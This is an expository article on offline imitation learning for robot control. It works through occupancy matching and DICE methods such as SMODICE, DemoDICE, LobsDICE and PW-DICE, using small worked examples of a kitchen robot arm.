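# Offline imitation learning from expert demonstrations and unlabelled data: what it recovers of intended behaviour

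## The problem: few expert demonstrations, much unlabelled data

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert, human or machine, performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to score. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a numerical reward for what the system does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, which is simple to demonstrate but can be hard to design a reward for. In *offline* imitation learning, the system has only stored data and cannot practise the task.

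Suppose a laboratory has a robot arm in front of a mock kitchen and wants it to open the microwave. An operator steers the arm through the task once and records it. The laboratory also has several thousand recordings from earlier projects, in which the same arm moved a kettle, opened a cabinet, dropped things or moved randomly under random commands. Nobody has labelled these recordings by task or by whether they succeeded. The problem is to use the one good recording and the thousands of others to build a controller that opens the microwave.

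The example is invented, but researchers work with similar data. In *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) use a simulated kitchen arm and recordings in which human operators complete only some of the jobs on the list. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) use a simulated arm that manipulates blocks, with 8,000 recorded episodes per task, of which between 161 and 298 serve as demonstrations. Demonstrations are scarcer because, as Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) point out in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, somebody has to collect them again for every new task, whereas recordings of everything else the robot has done already exist.

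The setting took its present form in 2020, when Żołna and colleagues introduced ORIL, which learns a reward by contrasting the expert demonstrations with the unlabelled data and then applies reinforcement learning to the stored data. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) instead matches how often the learned controller and the expert visit each situation. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier to set how much each recorded action counts.

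### States, policies and occupancy

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a *state* $s$, which for the kitchen arm includes the joint angles and the positions of objects such as the door and the kettle. The controller sends an *action* $a$, a command to the motors, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

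A Markov decision process also has a *reward* $r(s,a)$, a number that scores each step, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted total, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. In imitation learning the learner never receives the reward, but researchers who run a benchmark usually have this hidden reward and use it to grade the finished policy.

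The quantity that matters most for the methods in this field is *occupancy*, the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

A chain of three states is enough to compute it by hand. Call the states *away* (the hand is away from the microwave), *handle* (the hand is on the handle) and *open* (the door is open, and the arm stays put). The expert starts at *away*, reaches for the handle at once, and pulls at once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $1-\gamma$ is 0.1, and

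- $d(\text{away}) = 0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$, because the expert is there only at step 0;
- $d(\text{handle}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, because the expert is there only at step 1;
- $d(\text{open}) = 0.1 \times (0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 0.1 \times 8.1 = 0.81$.

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the three numbers add up to 1. A more hesitant policy might reach for the handle only half the time when it is at *away*. The chance that it is still at *away* after $t$ steps is then $0.5^t$, so $d(\text{away}) = 0.1 \times (1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots) \approx 0.18$. The other two occupancies are about 0.08 and 0.74. Both policies pass through the same states in the same order, but their occupancies differ because occupancy also depends on how quickly a policy moves through the states.

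The occupancy also determines the return. If the hidden reward is 1 for every step with the door open and 0 otherwise, the expert's return is $0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1$ and the hesitant policy's is about 7.4. For any reward that depends only on the state, the return is the sum of the rewards weighted by the occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. So a policy whose occupancy equals the expert's earns the expert's return under every such reward, including one that nobody has written down.

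A second version, state-action occupancy, counts states and actions together, $d(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that each valid state-action occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered as $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$. In states the policy never visits, this division is 0/0 and the occupancy does not determine the action. State occupancy does not always identify the policy, since two different actions may have the same effect.

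### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest imitation method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the demonstrations, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The method needs no interaction with the environment and no model of it, and it is still a standard method in robotics.

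The weakness of behaviour cloning appears when the policy runs. Suppose the cloned controller closes the gripper a centimetre short of the microwave handle. The operator never did that, so the demonstration contains no action to copy from that state. The network still outputs a command, which probably moves the arm to a state even less like those in the demonstration.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how these errors accumulate. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over a run of $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. The chance of a first slip during the run is roughly $T\epsilon$, and after a slip every remaining step, up to $T$ of them, may go wrong. With an error rate of one in a thousand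 over 100 steps, the arm would make 0.1 expected mistakes if it stayed among familiar states, but the bound allows 10. The bound is tight in the sense that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of $T$.

How often that worst case occurs in practice is less clear than textbooks suggest. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic objective above, a deterministic expert and a single policy shared across all time steps, the shortfall in reward grows only in proportion to $T$, and not at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. Their main analysis assumes that the learner's family of policies includes the expert's. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that the shortfall grows strongly with length in experiments where that assumption fails,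 and suggests that this mismatch may contribute more to the growth than the shortage of samples does.

Robots have a further difficulty because motor commands are continuous, so a learner never copies them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The result covers every algorithm that learns from expert data alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. Expert data with enough spread removes the problem for cloning. The proof also assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to commands. A large set of other recordings provides some information about this response, though much less than full knowledge of the dynamics, so the assumption no longer fully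 holds.

Experiments with robots show cloned policies drifting in this way, though other causes also affect the results. For *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 50 human demonstrations for each of 90 simulated tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current view succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, while those that committed to a short sequence of actions succeeded in 89.2%. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators pause for several steps at the handle before they pull. A policy with no memory cannot learn how long to wait, because the view hardly changes during the pause, so it learns to wait or move with some probability at each step. When it runs, it departs from the demonstrations at that point and ends up in states they never showed. Lazzati and colleagues attribute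 the overall gap partly to habits like the pause, partly to compounding error, and partly to an averaging effect of predicting sequences.

The amount of expert data matters a lot. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) compares training sets of 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 scripted demonstrations, and compounding error was significant only with 100. A laboratory with one demonstration of the microwave task has far fewer than that.

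### What "offline" rules out, and what each dataset supplies

The offline setting rules out two well-known ways to limit compounding error. The first is to ask the expert for help during training. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, the learner runs its own policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total error then grows only in proportion to $T$. However, the operator may not be available to answer questions. The second is to let the system try actions and observe the results, which is slow on a real robot arm and can break things.

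The *expert dataset* is a small set of demonstrations of the wanted task. The *task-agnostic dataset* contains states and actions from behaviour of unknown quality, with no rewards. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) describes the ideal way to use the two together. The learner works out from the task-agnostic data how the environment behaves, and uses that knowledge to follow the states in the expert data.

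The three-state chain shows how this can work even if no old recording contains the whole task. In one recording, the arm reaches from *away* to *handle* and lets go. In another, it starts at *handle* and pulls the door open. In a third, it pushes at the handle and slips back to *away*. The demonstration shows the order *away*, *handle*, *open*. Together, the recordings and the demonstration show that the right commands are reach and then pull. If no recording contained a pull at the handle, and the demonstration came without its commands, the data would not show which command leads from *handle* to *open*. The requirement that the task-agnostic data contain the states (or the states and actions) that the expert visits is called *coverage*.

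Real tasks have far more than three states, but they share parts. Yan and colleagues note that a robot uses the same skills, such as moving the arm and grabbing items, in many jobs. Their method relies on the task-agnostic data containing at least some long stretches of near-expert behaviour.

The learner still has to find those stretches, and the two obvious shortcuts, cloning only the demonstrations and cloning all the data, are both unreliable. Żołna and colleagues tried both on tasks with a maximum score of 400. On a sliding task, cloning only the demonstrations scored 181 and cloning everything scored 103. On a task of stacking a banana, the order reversed, with 129 for the demonstrations alone and 210 for everything. Neither shortcut worked better on both tasks, even though the unlabelled data contained many successful episodes, since about a quarter of all episodes succeeded and only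 a small part of those went into the expert set.

### Demonstrations with and without actions

Expert datasets either pair each state with the expert's action or contain only states. An operator who moves a robot's arm by hand can produce the first kind, because the robot can log its own joint angles and torques. A video of a person opening a microwave is an example of the second. It doesn't record the person's muscle commands, which a robot arm couldn't use anyway. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot learning from a fast one. The slow robot cannot copy the fast robot's movements command for command, but it may be able to visit the same places.

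The role of the task-agnostic data depends on whether the expert's actions are available. If they are, a policy can clone the demonstrations, and the extra data helps mainly with situations the expert never met. Kim and colleagues start from this case, where demonstrations cover a small fraction of the possible states and actions, and a policy trained on them alone easily strays outside that fraction. If only the expert's states are available, there are no expert actions to clone, and only the task-agnostic dataset links states to actions. In the extreme case, the expert data is just a few examples of the finished job, such as pictures of an open microwave.

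### Actions, state visits and goals

A method can "recover" the expert's behaviour in three senses, and it may succeed in one but fail in another, so it needs testing in all three. It may recover the expert's *actions*, giving the same command in the same state. It may recover the expert's *state visits*, matching the expert's occupancy with whatever commands achieve this. Or it may recover the *goal* the expert was pursuing, which would let it act correctly even if the microwave were moved to another shelf.

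How a learner should treat the demonstrator's pause at the drawer handle depends on what it aims to match. If it aims to match the actions, it should hold still at the handle as the demonstrator did. If it aims to match state visits, it should spend the same share of its time there. If it aims at the goal, the right behaviour depends on why the demonstrator paused. The robot should wait whenever its grip is doubtful if the demonstrator was checking the grip, but it should not wait at all if the demonstrator was merely hesitating. Lazzati and colleagues offer a secure grip only as a possible explanation, and the recording is not enough to confirm it.

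A learner that reproduces the expert's actions in every state the expert visits also visits the same states, because the same actions in the same environment have the same results. But a learner can visit the same states without reproducing the actions, since a firm pull and a gentle one may both open a door. State visits reveal even less about the expert's goals than about its actions. Burnwal and colleagues call the search for the expert's reward function an ill-defined problem because many reward functions can explain one optimal policy. For example, if a recording stops once a microwave is open, it looks the same whether the person wanted to put a cup in or air it out.

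*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) observes that some applications require perfect imitation while others need only a looser match in behaviour or outcome. The choice of target matters most when the expert performs poorly. Foster and colleagues ask only that the learner do about as well as the expert, and they state that the expert need not be optimal. By that standard, a robot that copies an operator's fumble has succeeded. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts the same result as a failure, because the robot learned the policy the operator carried out, not the one the operator intended.

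## How matching state distributions turns into weighted copying

With three states and three recordings, it is easy to see that the arm should copy the reach command and then the pull command. SMODICE, which Ma and colleagues tested on their simulated kitchen arm, identifies which actions to copy when there are a million recorded steps and the expert's actions are missing. It weights every recorded action, then runs behavioural cloning on the task-agnostic dataset with those weights. It derives the weights from the requirement that the learner visit states as often as the expert did.

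SMODICE is one of the DICE ("distribution correction estimation") methods, which estimate the ratio between a target policy's occupancy and the dataset's, and use that ratio to weight the copying. One step of the derivation changes the objective in a way that draws the learner towards whatever behaviour the dataset contains.

### From the learner's visits to the dataset's

Write $d^\pi$ for the learner's occupancy, $d^E$ for the expert's and $d^O$ for that of the task-agnostic dataset. SMODICE starts from the aim

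$$\min_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\,\|\,d^E(s)\big) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\log\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^E(s)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. In the microwave chain, the expert's occupancies are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. The hesitant policy, which reaches for the handle only half the time, has a divergence of 0.03 from them, while a policy that never leaves *away* has a divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The order of the two distributions matters because, in this order, skipping some of the expert's states increases the divergence only a little, but spending any time in a state the expert never visits makes it infinite.

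The sum is weighted by the learner's own visits. An offline learner can't run its policy to count them, and the visits in its data came from other policies. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) explains why the usual DICE rearrangement fails here. Without the expert's actions, the rearranged formula depends on which state would follow each expert state if the learner were acting. Predicting that state requires a model of the environment, which is hard to estimate.

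Ma and colleagues use an upper bound instead. The first step is to multiply and divide by $d^O(s)$ inside the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\|d^E(s)\big) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\log\frac{d^O(s)}{d^E(s)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\|d^O(s)\big).$$

So far nothing has changed, provided that the dataset contains every state the expert visits (the coverage condition). The second step replaces the last term with its state-action version, which is never smaller:

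$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\|d^E(s)\big) \le \sum_s d^\pi(s)\log\frac{d^O(s)}{d^E(s)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\|d^O(s,a)\big).$$

SMODICE minimises the right-hand side. In the slides for their talk, Ma and colleagues label its first term a "reward function" and its second a "constraint". The constraint is the reason for accepting a looser target. If the penalty concerned states alone, the best policy would take whichever action seemed to lead to the best next state, even if no recording contained that action and its effects could only be guessed. The state-action penalty is infinite for such actions, which limits the search to recorded ones.

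### The discriminator and the pseudo-reward

With its sign reversed, the first term rewards the learner for each visit to a state $s$ by

$$R(s) = \log\frac{d^E(s)}{d^O(s)}.$$

This is the pseudo-reward. In a small problem the learner can count visits and divide. A robot's states are continuous and hardly ever repeat, so SMODICE trains a discriminator $c(s)$ to tell expert states, labelled 1, from task-agnostic states, labelled 0. The best possible discriminator outputs $c(s) = d^E(s)/(d^E(s)+d^O(s))$, which gives $R(s) = \log\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)}$. (The signs that Ma and colleagues print for this step are inconsistent, and anyone who followed them literally would give the expert's states the lowest scores. Yan and colleagues print the version used here.)

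Suppose the laboratory's old recordings spend 60% of their discounted time at *away*, 30% at *handle* and 10% at *open*. The discriminator's ideal outputs are then 0.14, 0.23 and 0.89, and the pseudo-rewards are −1.79, −1.20 and 2.09. *Open* has a high pseudo-reward because it is common in the demonstration and rare in the recordings. If the laboratory added recordings of the arm resting beside an open microwave until *open* took up 81% of the dataset, the pseudo-reward for *open* would fall to zero, even though the operator still wanted the same thing. $R$ used outside the method is therefore a poor guide to what the expert wanted.

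Maximising $R$ alone would also be a mistake, because the learner would go to the state with the highest ratio and stay there as long as it could. The KL term prevents this by penalising the learner for visiting a state more often than it appears in the dataset. The reward and the penalty for states balance exactly when the learner visits states in the same proportions as the expert.

The discriminator does not need the whole state. When the demonstrator has a different body, Ma and colleagues train it only on what the two bodies share, such as position in a maze. They also show that when the expert data are just examples of the finished job, a policy is likely to succeed if its occupancy is close to the distribution of those successful states. This amounts to imitating an expert who teleports to the goal in one step, which no real policy can do. Even the best policy in the microwave chain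 spends 19% of its discounted time at *away* and *handle*, so its exact divergence from a set of open-microwave examples is infinite. The method works in practice because a trained discriminator's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps every pseudo-reward finite.

### The flow constraint and its multiplier

The objective still depends on the learner's own visits. Removing that dependence requires a change of variable, so SMODICE searches over occupancies $d(s,a)$ directly and recovers the policy at the end. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for the closely related DemoDICE, the problem is generally not convex in the policy but becomes convex in the occupancy. A convex problem has no local optimum worse than the global one for the search to get stuck in.

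However, most tables of numbers that add up to 1 are not the occupancy of any policy. A table that put all the weight on *open* would describe an arm that never had to reach for the handle. Valid occupancies satisfy a *flow constraint* in every state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} d(\bar s,\bar a)\,T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side is the supply of visits to $s$, from runs that start there and from moves out of other states. The expert's occupancies pass the test. The supply at *handle* is $0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.09$, and at *open* it is $0.9 \times (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.81$.

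The full problem is now to maximise $\mathbb{E}_d[R(s)] - \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^O)$ over non-negative $d$, subject to one flow constraint per state. The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking a constraint. Call the price for state $s$ $V(s)$. A visit to $s$ uses up one unit of supply, at price $V(s)$, and the action taken there creates $\gamma$ units of supply at the next state, worth $\gamma V(s')$. Collecting everything that depends on a visit to $(s,a)$ gives

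$$A(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] - V(s),$$

and the problem becomes

$$\min_V \max_{d\ge 0}\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V(s) + \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,A(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^O).$$

Readers who know reinforcement learning will recognise $A$ as an advantage and $V$ as a value function, although $V$ entered as a price.

For a fixed $V$, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The best $d$ multiplies the dataset's occupancy by $\exp A$ and rescales the result to add up to 1:

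$$d(s,a) = \frac{d^O(s,a)\exp A(s,a)}{Z},\qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{d^O}[\exp A].$$

Putting this back leaves a minimisation over $V$ alone, the *dual problem*:

$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V(s) + \log\sum_{s,a} d^O(s,a)\,\exp A(s,a).$$

The learner's visits have disappeared. Both averages run over things the laboratory has on disk, namely starting states and recorded steps.

The minimisation adjusts $V$ until the visits that $d$ assigns to each state match those supplied by the moves into it. In the microwave chain, *open* has a high pseudo-reward, so at first the formula for $d$ assigns it more visits than the moves into it can supply. Training therefore raises $V(\text{open})$, which reduces the visits assigned to *open* and gives more weight to actions that lead there, such as the recorded pull at the handle. The formula then assigns *handle* more visits than the moves into it can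 supply, so $V(\text{handle})$ rises too, and the recorded reach from *away* gains weight. This is how the reach can get credit for an open door even if the recording that contains it ended with the arm letting go.

### From weights to a policy

Once $V$ has settled, every recorded action has the weight

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^O(s,a)} = \frac{\exp A(s,a)}{Z},$$

where $d^*$ is the optimal occupancy. The last step is weighted behavioural cloning, which minimises

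$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^O}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Apart from the weight, this is the ordinary cloning loss on the task-agnostic dataset. An action with weight 8 counts as if it appeared eight times in the recordings, and one with weight 0.1 has little effect.

Training fits the discriminator, then $V$, then the policy, each in a separate stage. Many earlier imitation methods alternate between improving the policy and improving an estimate of how good it is, and without new experience to correct them, errors in one cause errors in the other. Ma and colleagues attribute much of SMODICE's stability to keeping the stages separate. Burnwal and colleagues treat this separation as the defining feature of DICE methods in general, which first solve for an occupancy and then fit a policy to it.

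Ma and colleagues also allow other divergences in place of KL in the penalty, mainly the $\chi^2$ divergence. The weights are then $\max(0, A(s,a)+1)$, so the worst recorded actions get no weight, whereas under KL every recorded action gets some. The upper bound holds only if the replacement is at least as large as KL. The $\chi^2$ divergence always is, but the paper uses half of it, which can be smaller than KL. For example, if two actions are equally common in the data and the learner always takes one of them, half the $\chi^2$ divergence is 0.50 and KL is 0.69. The $\chi^2$ variant may still work well, but the theorem does not fully cover it.

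A second approximation matters only when outcomes are partly random. The formula for $A$ averages $V(s')$ over every state that might follow an action, but a recording contains only the state that did follow. In practice, the learner uses that single outcome, as Yan and colleagues say of their own method and its predecessors. Because the weight is an exponential, lucky outcomes then count for too much. Suppose a hard yank opens the door half the time, reaching a state with $V = 2$, and jams it otherwise, with $V = -2$, while a steady pull always reaches a state with $V = 0$. With $\gamma$ near 1, the exact formula treats the yank and the pull alike. With single outcomes, the yank's average factor is $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.8$, while the pull's is 1. The learner therefore favours the yank almost four to one, although nothing the expert did supports that preference.

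The dual problem also relies on trajectories without gaps. If a state appears only as the last one before a gap, the data contain no step out of it to constrain $V$ there, and $V$ can diverge.

### The pull towards the behaviour policy

The upper bound replaced a penalty on states with a penalty on states and actions. The chain rule for KL divergence shows exactly what this added:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\|d^O(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\|d^O(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\pi^O(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

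Here $\pi^O$ is the behaviour policy, the proportions in which the dataset's actions occur in each state. Substituting this into the upper bound, the $d^O(s)$ terms cancel and SMODICE's objective becomes

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\|d^E(s)\big)}_{\text{match the expert's visits}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\pi^O(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{act like the dataset}}.$$

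The first term is the original aim. The second penalises the learner for choosing actions in different proportions from the old recordings, and the derivation fixes its strength at 1.

The same pull shows up in the policy. Dividing $d^*(s,a)$ by its sum over actions cancels $R(s)$ and $V(s)$, which are the same for every action in a state, and leaves

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi^O(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\big).$$

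The learner copies the actions in the dataset, giving more weight to those with valuable consequences. Two actions with the same consequences get the same weight, so their relative proportions stay as they were in the data. If a firm pull and a gentle pull both open the microwave, and 90% of the recorded pulls are firm, the learner pulls firmly 90% of the time, even if the expert was always gentle. This does no harm if only the states visited matter. But if the expert was gentle to spare the hinge, and the recorded state doesn't include hinge wear, the learner fails to recover what the expert intended.

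The pull also affects choices that do change the outcome. Suppose that from a start state, action $a$ leads to a state $G$ and action $b$ to a state $B$, and that both $G$ and $B$ are absorbing, meaning that the system stays there for good. The expert picks $a$ 90% of the time and the dataset contains $a$ 10% of the time. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of picking $a$. Every policy spends a share $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time at the start and the remaining $\gamma$ in $G$ or $B$. The objective is therefore

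$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,0.9) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,0.1),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ compares two choices made with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average on the scale of log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,p = \gamma\ln 9 - (1-\gamma)\ln 9 = (2\gamma-1)\ln 9.$$

The learner picks $a$ with probability 0.50 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.85 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.90 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

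The weights lead to the same answer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each recorded $a$ has weight 8.53 and each recorded $b$ has weight 0.163. Among 100 recorded choices, the ten $a$'s have a total weight of 85.3 and the ninety $b$'s have 14.7, so cloning the weighted data chooses $a$ with probability 0.85. The calculation uses exact occupancies and a perfect discriminator, so more data would not move the learner closer to 0.90.

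The distortion in this example is small with the discount factors near 1 that are common in practice, because the choice happens once and its consequences last for ever. If $G$ and $B$ instead both lead straight back to the start, the learner faces the same choice every other step. The start then takes up a share $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the discounted time, and $G$ and $B$ together take up $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. The same calculation gives $\mathrm{logit}\,p = -\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\ln 9$.

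| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Probability of $a$, choice made once | Probability of $a$, choice made every other step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When the choice recurs, the learner never gets past 0.50, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. It incurs the penalty for departing from the dataset at every choice, and each choice affects only one step of state visits. The pull toward the dataset is therefore weak for rare decisions with lasting effects, such as which object to reach for, and strong for frequent decisions with brief effects, which include much of a robot's moment-to-moment control.

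If the behaviour policy is competent, the penalty's pull towards it keeps the learner on well-tried actions, which is useful when the estimates of $V$ are rough. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that penalties of this type can be too conservative, especially when the extra data are very poor, and proposes a looser constraint. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* argues that DICE methods in general either need strict coverage or add a penalty that limits performance. Its method, ReDICE, matches mixtures of expert and other data to avoid needing either.

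*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of constraint. Its learner has demonstrations from a fast expert who is sometimes unsafe and from a safe expert who may be slow. A KL penalty towards the safe expert would also teach the learner to be slow, so *DexDICE* requires only that the learner keep to state-action pairs the safe expert uses at all, and lets the learner choose how often to use each. Applying this kind of constraint to the task-agnostic dataset would remove the distortion in the worked example, because the dataset contains both $a$ and $b$ and the learner could pick $a$ 90% of the time. However, the learner has to judge which pairs are permitted. With continuous states, that means setting a threshold on a classifier's output, which may wrongly exclude a rare but useful action.

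### DemoDICE: matching states and actions

DemoDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues, came out at about the same time as SMODICE and needs the expert's actions. In the form that Chu and colleagues give, its objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\|d^E(s,a)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\|d^U(s,a)\big),$$

where $d^U$ is the occupancy of the demonstrations and the other recordings pooled together. The derivation follows the same steps as SMODICE's. The pseudo-reward now scores actions as well as states, $r(s,a) = \log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}$, and the weights are proportional to $\exp\frac{A(s,a)}{1+\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the weights more equal, which brings the result closer to plain cloning of all the data.

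The pull towards the dataset is explicit here, and the user sets its strength. If there are too few demonstrations to change the pooled proportions noticeably, both versions of the worked example give

$$\mathrm{logit}\,p = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\ln 9,$$

whatever the discount factor. With $\alpha = 1$ the learner picks $a$ half the time, with $\alpha = 0.1$ it picks $a$ 86% of the time, and as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero it approaches the expert's 90%. DemoDICE can also separate the firm pull from the gentle one, since the expert's actions enter the pseudo-reward directly. An expert who was always gentle gives the firm pull a score of minus infinity in the exact calculation, and the learner drops it.

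### LobsDICE: matching pairs of successive states

A state distribution doesn't record the order of visits. A robot that patrols three rooms in a ring, starting equally often in each, spends a third of its time in every room whether it goes clockwise or anticlockwise. If the expert goes clockwise and nearly all the recordings go anticlockwise, their state distributions are still identical. SMODICE's pseudo-reward is then zero everywhere and every weight is 1, so the learner clones the dataset. It patrols the wrong way while perfectly meeting the original aim of matching the expert's state distribution.

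Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *LobsDICE*, avoid this by matching pairs of successive states, which also requires no expert actions:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,s')\|d^E(s,s')\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\|d^O(s,a)\big).$$

The discriminator now takes two states at a time as input, so it can distinguish a clockwise move from an anticlockwise one. The derivation needs a second set of multipliers, one for every pair of states, to keep the pair occupancy consistent with the state-action occupancy. There are far more pairs than states, which would make training much harder, but the extra multipliers have a closed-form solution. Training therefore searches over only one function of the state, with almost the same loss as DemoDICE. The practical loss applies the closed-form solution to one recorded outcome at a time, so it is exact only when the environment is deterministic.

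The second advantage concerns the upper bound. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* had already bounded the pair divergence in the way SMODICE bounds the state divergence. The gap in its bound is the KL divergence between $d^\pi(a\mid s,s')$ and $d^O(a\mid s,s')$, which measures how differently the learner and the dataset choose among actions that produce the same move from $s$ to $s'$. This gap is zero if only one action can produce each move. The LobsDICE paper describes both bounds as potentially loose. By the chain rule, SMODICE's gap is the larger of the two, since it also includes differences in which moves the policies make. In the worked example, $a$ and $b$ lead to different states, so the earlier method's gap is zero and that method would recover the expert's 90%.

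LobsDICE optimises the pair divergence directly and adds the dataset penalty separately, with a weight $\alpha$ that can be small. In the worked example it gives the same probabilities as DemoDICE. The firm and gentle pulls still keep their proportions from the data. This is true of any method in this family that isn't given the expert's actions, because the demonstration doesn't distinguish the two pulls and only the dataset can set their proportions.

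### PW-DICE: taking distance into account

KL divergence treats states as either identical or different. A gripper one centimetre short of the handle is as wrong as a gripper on the floor if the expert visited neither position. In practice the discriminator softens this, because a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar scores, but nothing in the objective asks it to. PW-DICE, which Yan and colleagues introduced, uses the Wasserstein distance, whose usual picture is a pile of earth. To turn the learner's distribution of visits into the expert's, one has to shift probability from some states to others, and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan. If $\Pi(s_i,s_j)$ is the amount moved from learner state $s_i$ to expert state $s_j$, and $c(s_i,s_j)$ is the cost per unit, the aim is

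$$\min_{\Pi,\pi}\;\sum_{i,j}\Pi(s_i,s_j)\,c(s_i,s_j),$$

subject to the flow constraint and to the condition that the plan start from the learner's occupancy and end at the expert's. In a small problem, a standard linear-programming solver finds the exact answer. For robots, Yan and colleagues add two penalties that make the problem smooth. One, with weight $\epsilon_1$, keeps the plan spread out, and the other, with weight $\epsilon_2$, is $\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi(s,a)\|d^O(s,a))$ again. The dual now has three multipliers per state instead of one: a price like $V$, a cost of loading probability at a learner state and a cost of unloading it at an expert state. The policy still comes from weighted behavioural cloning.

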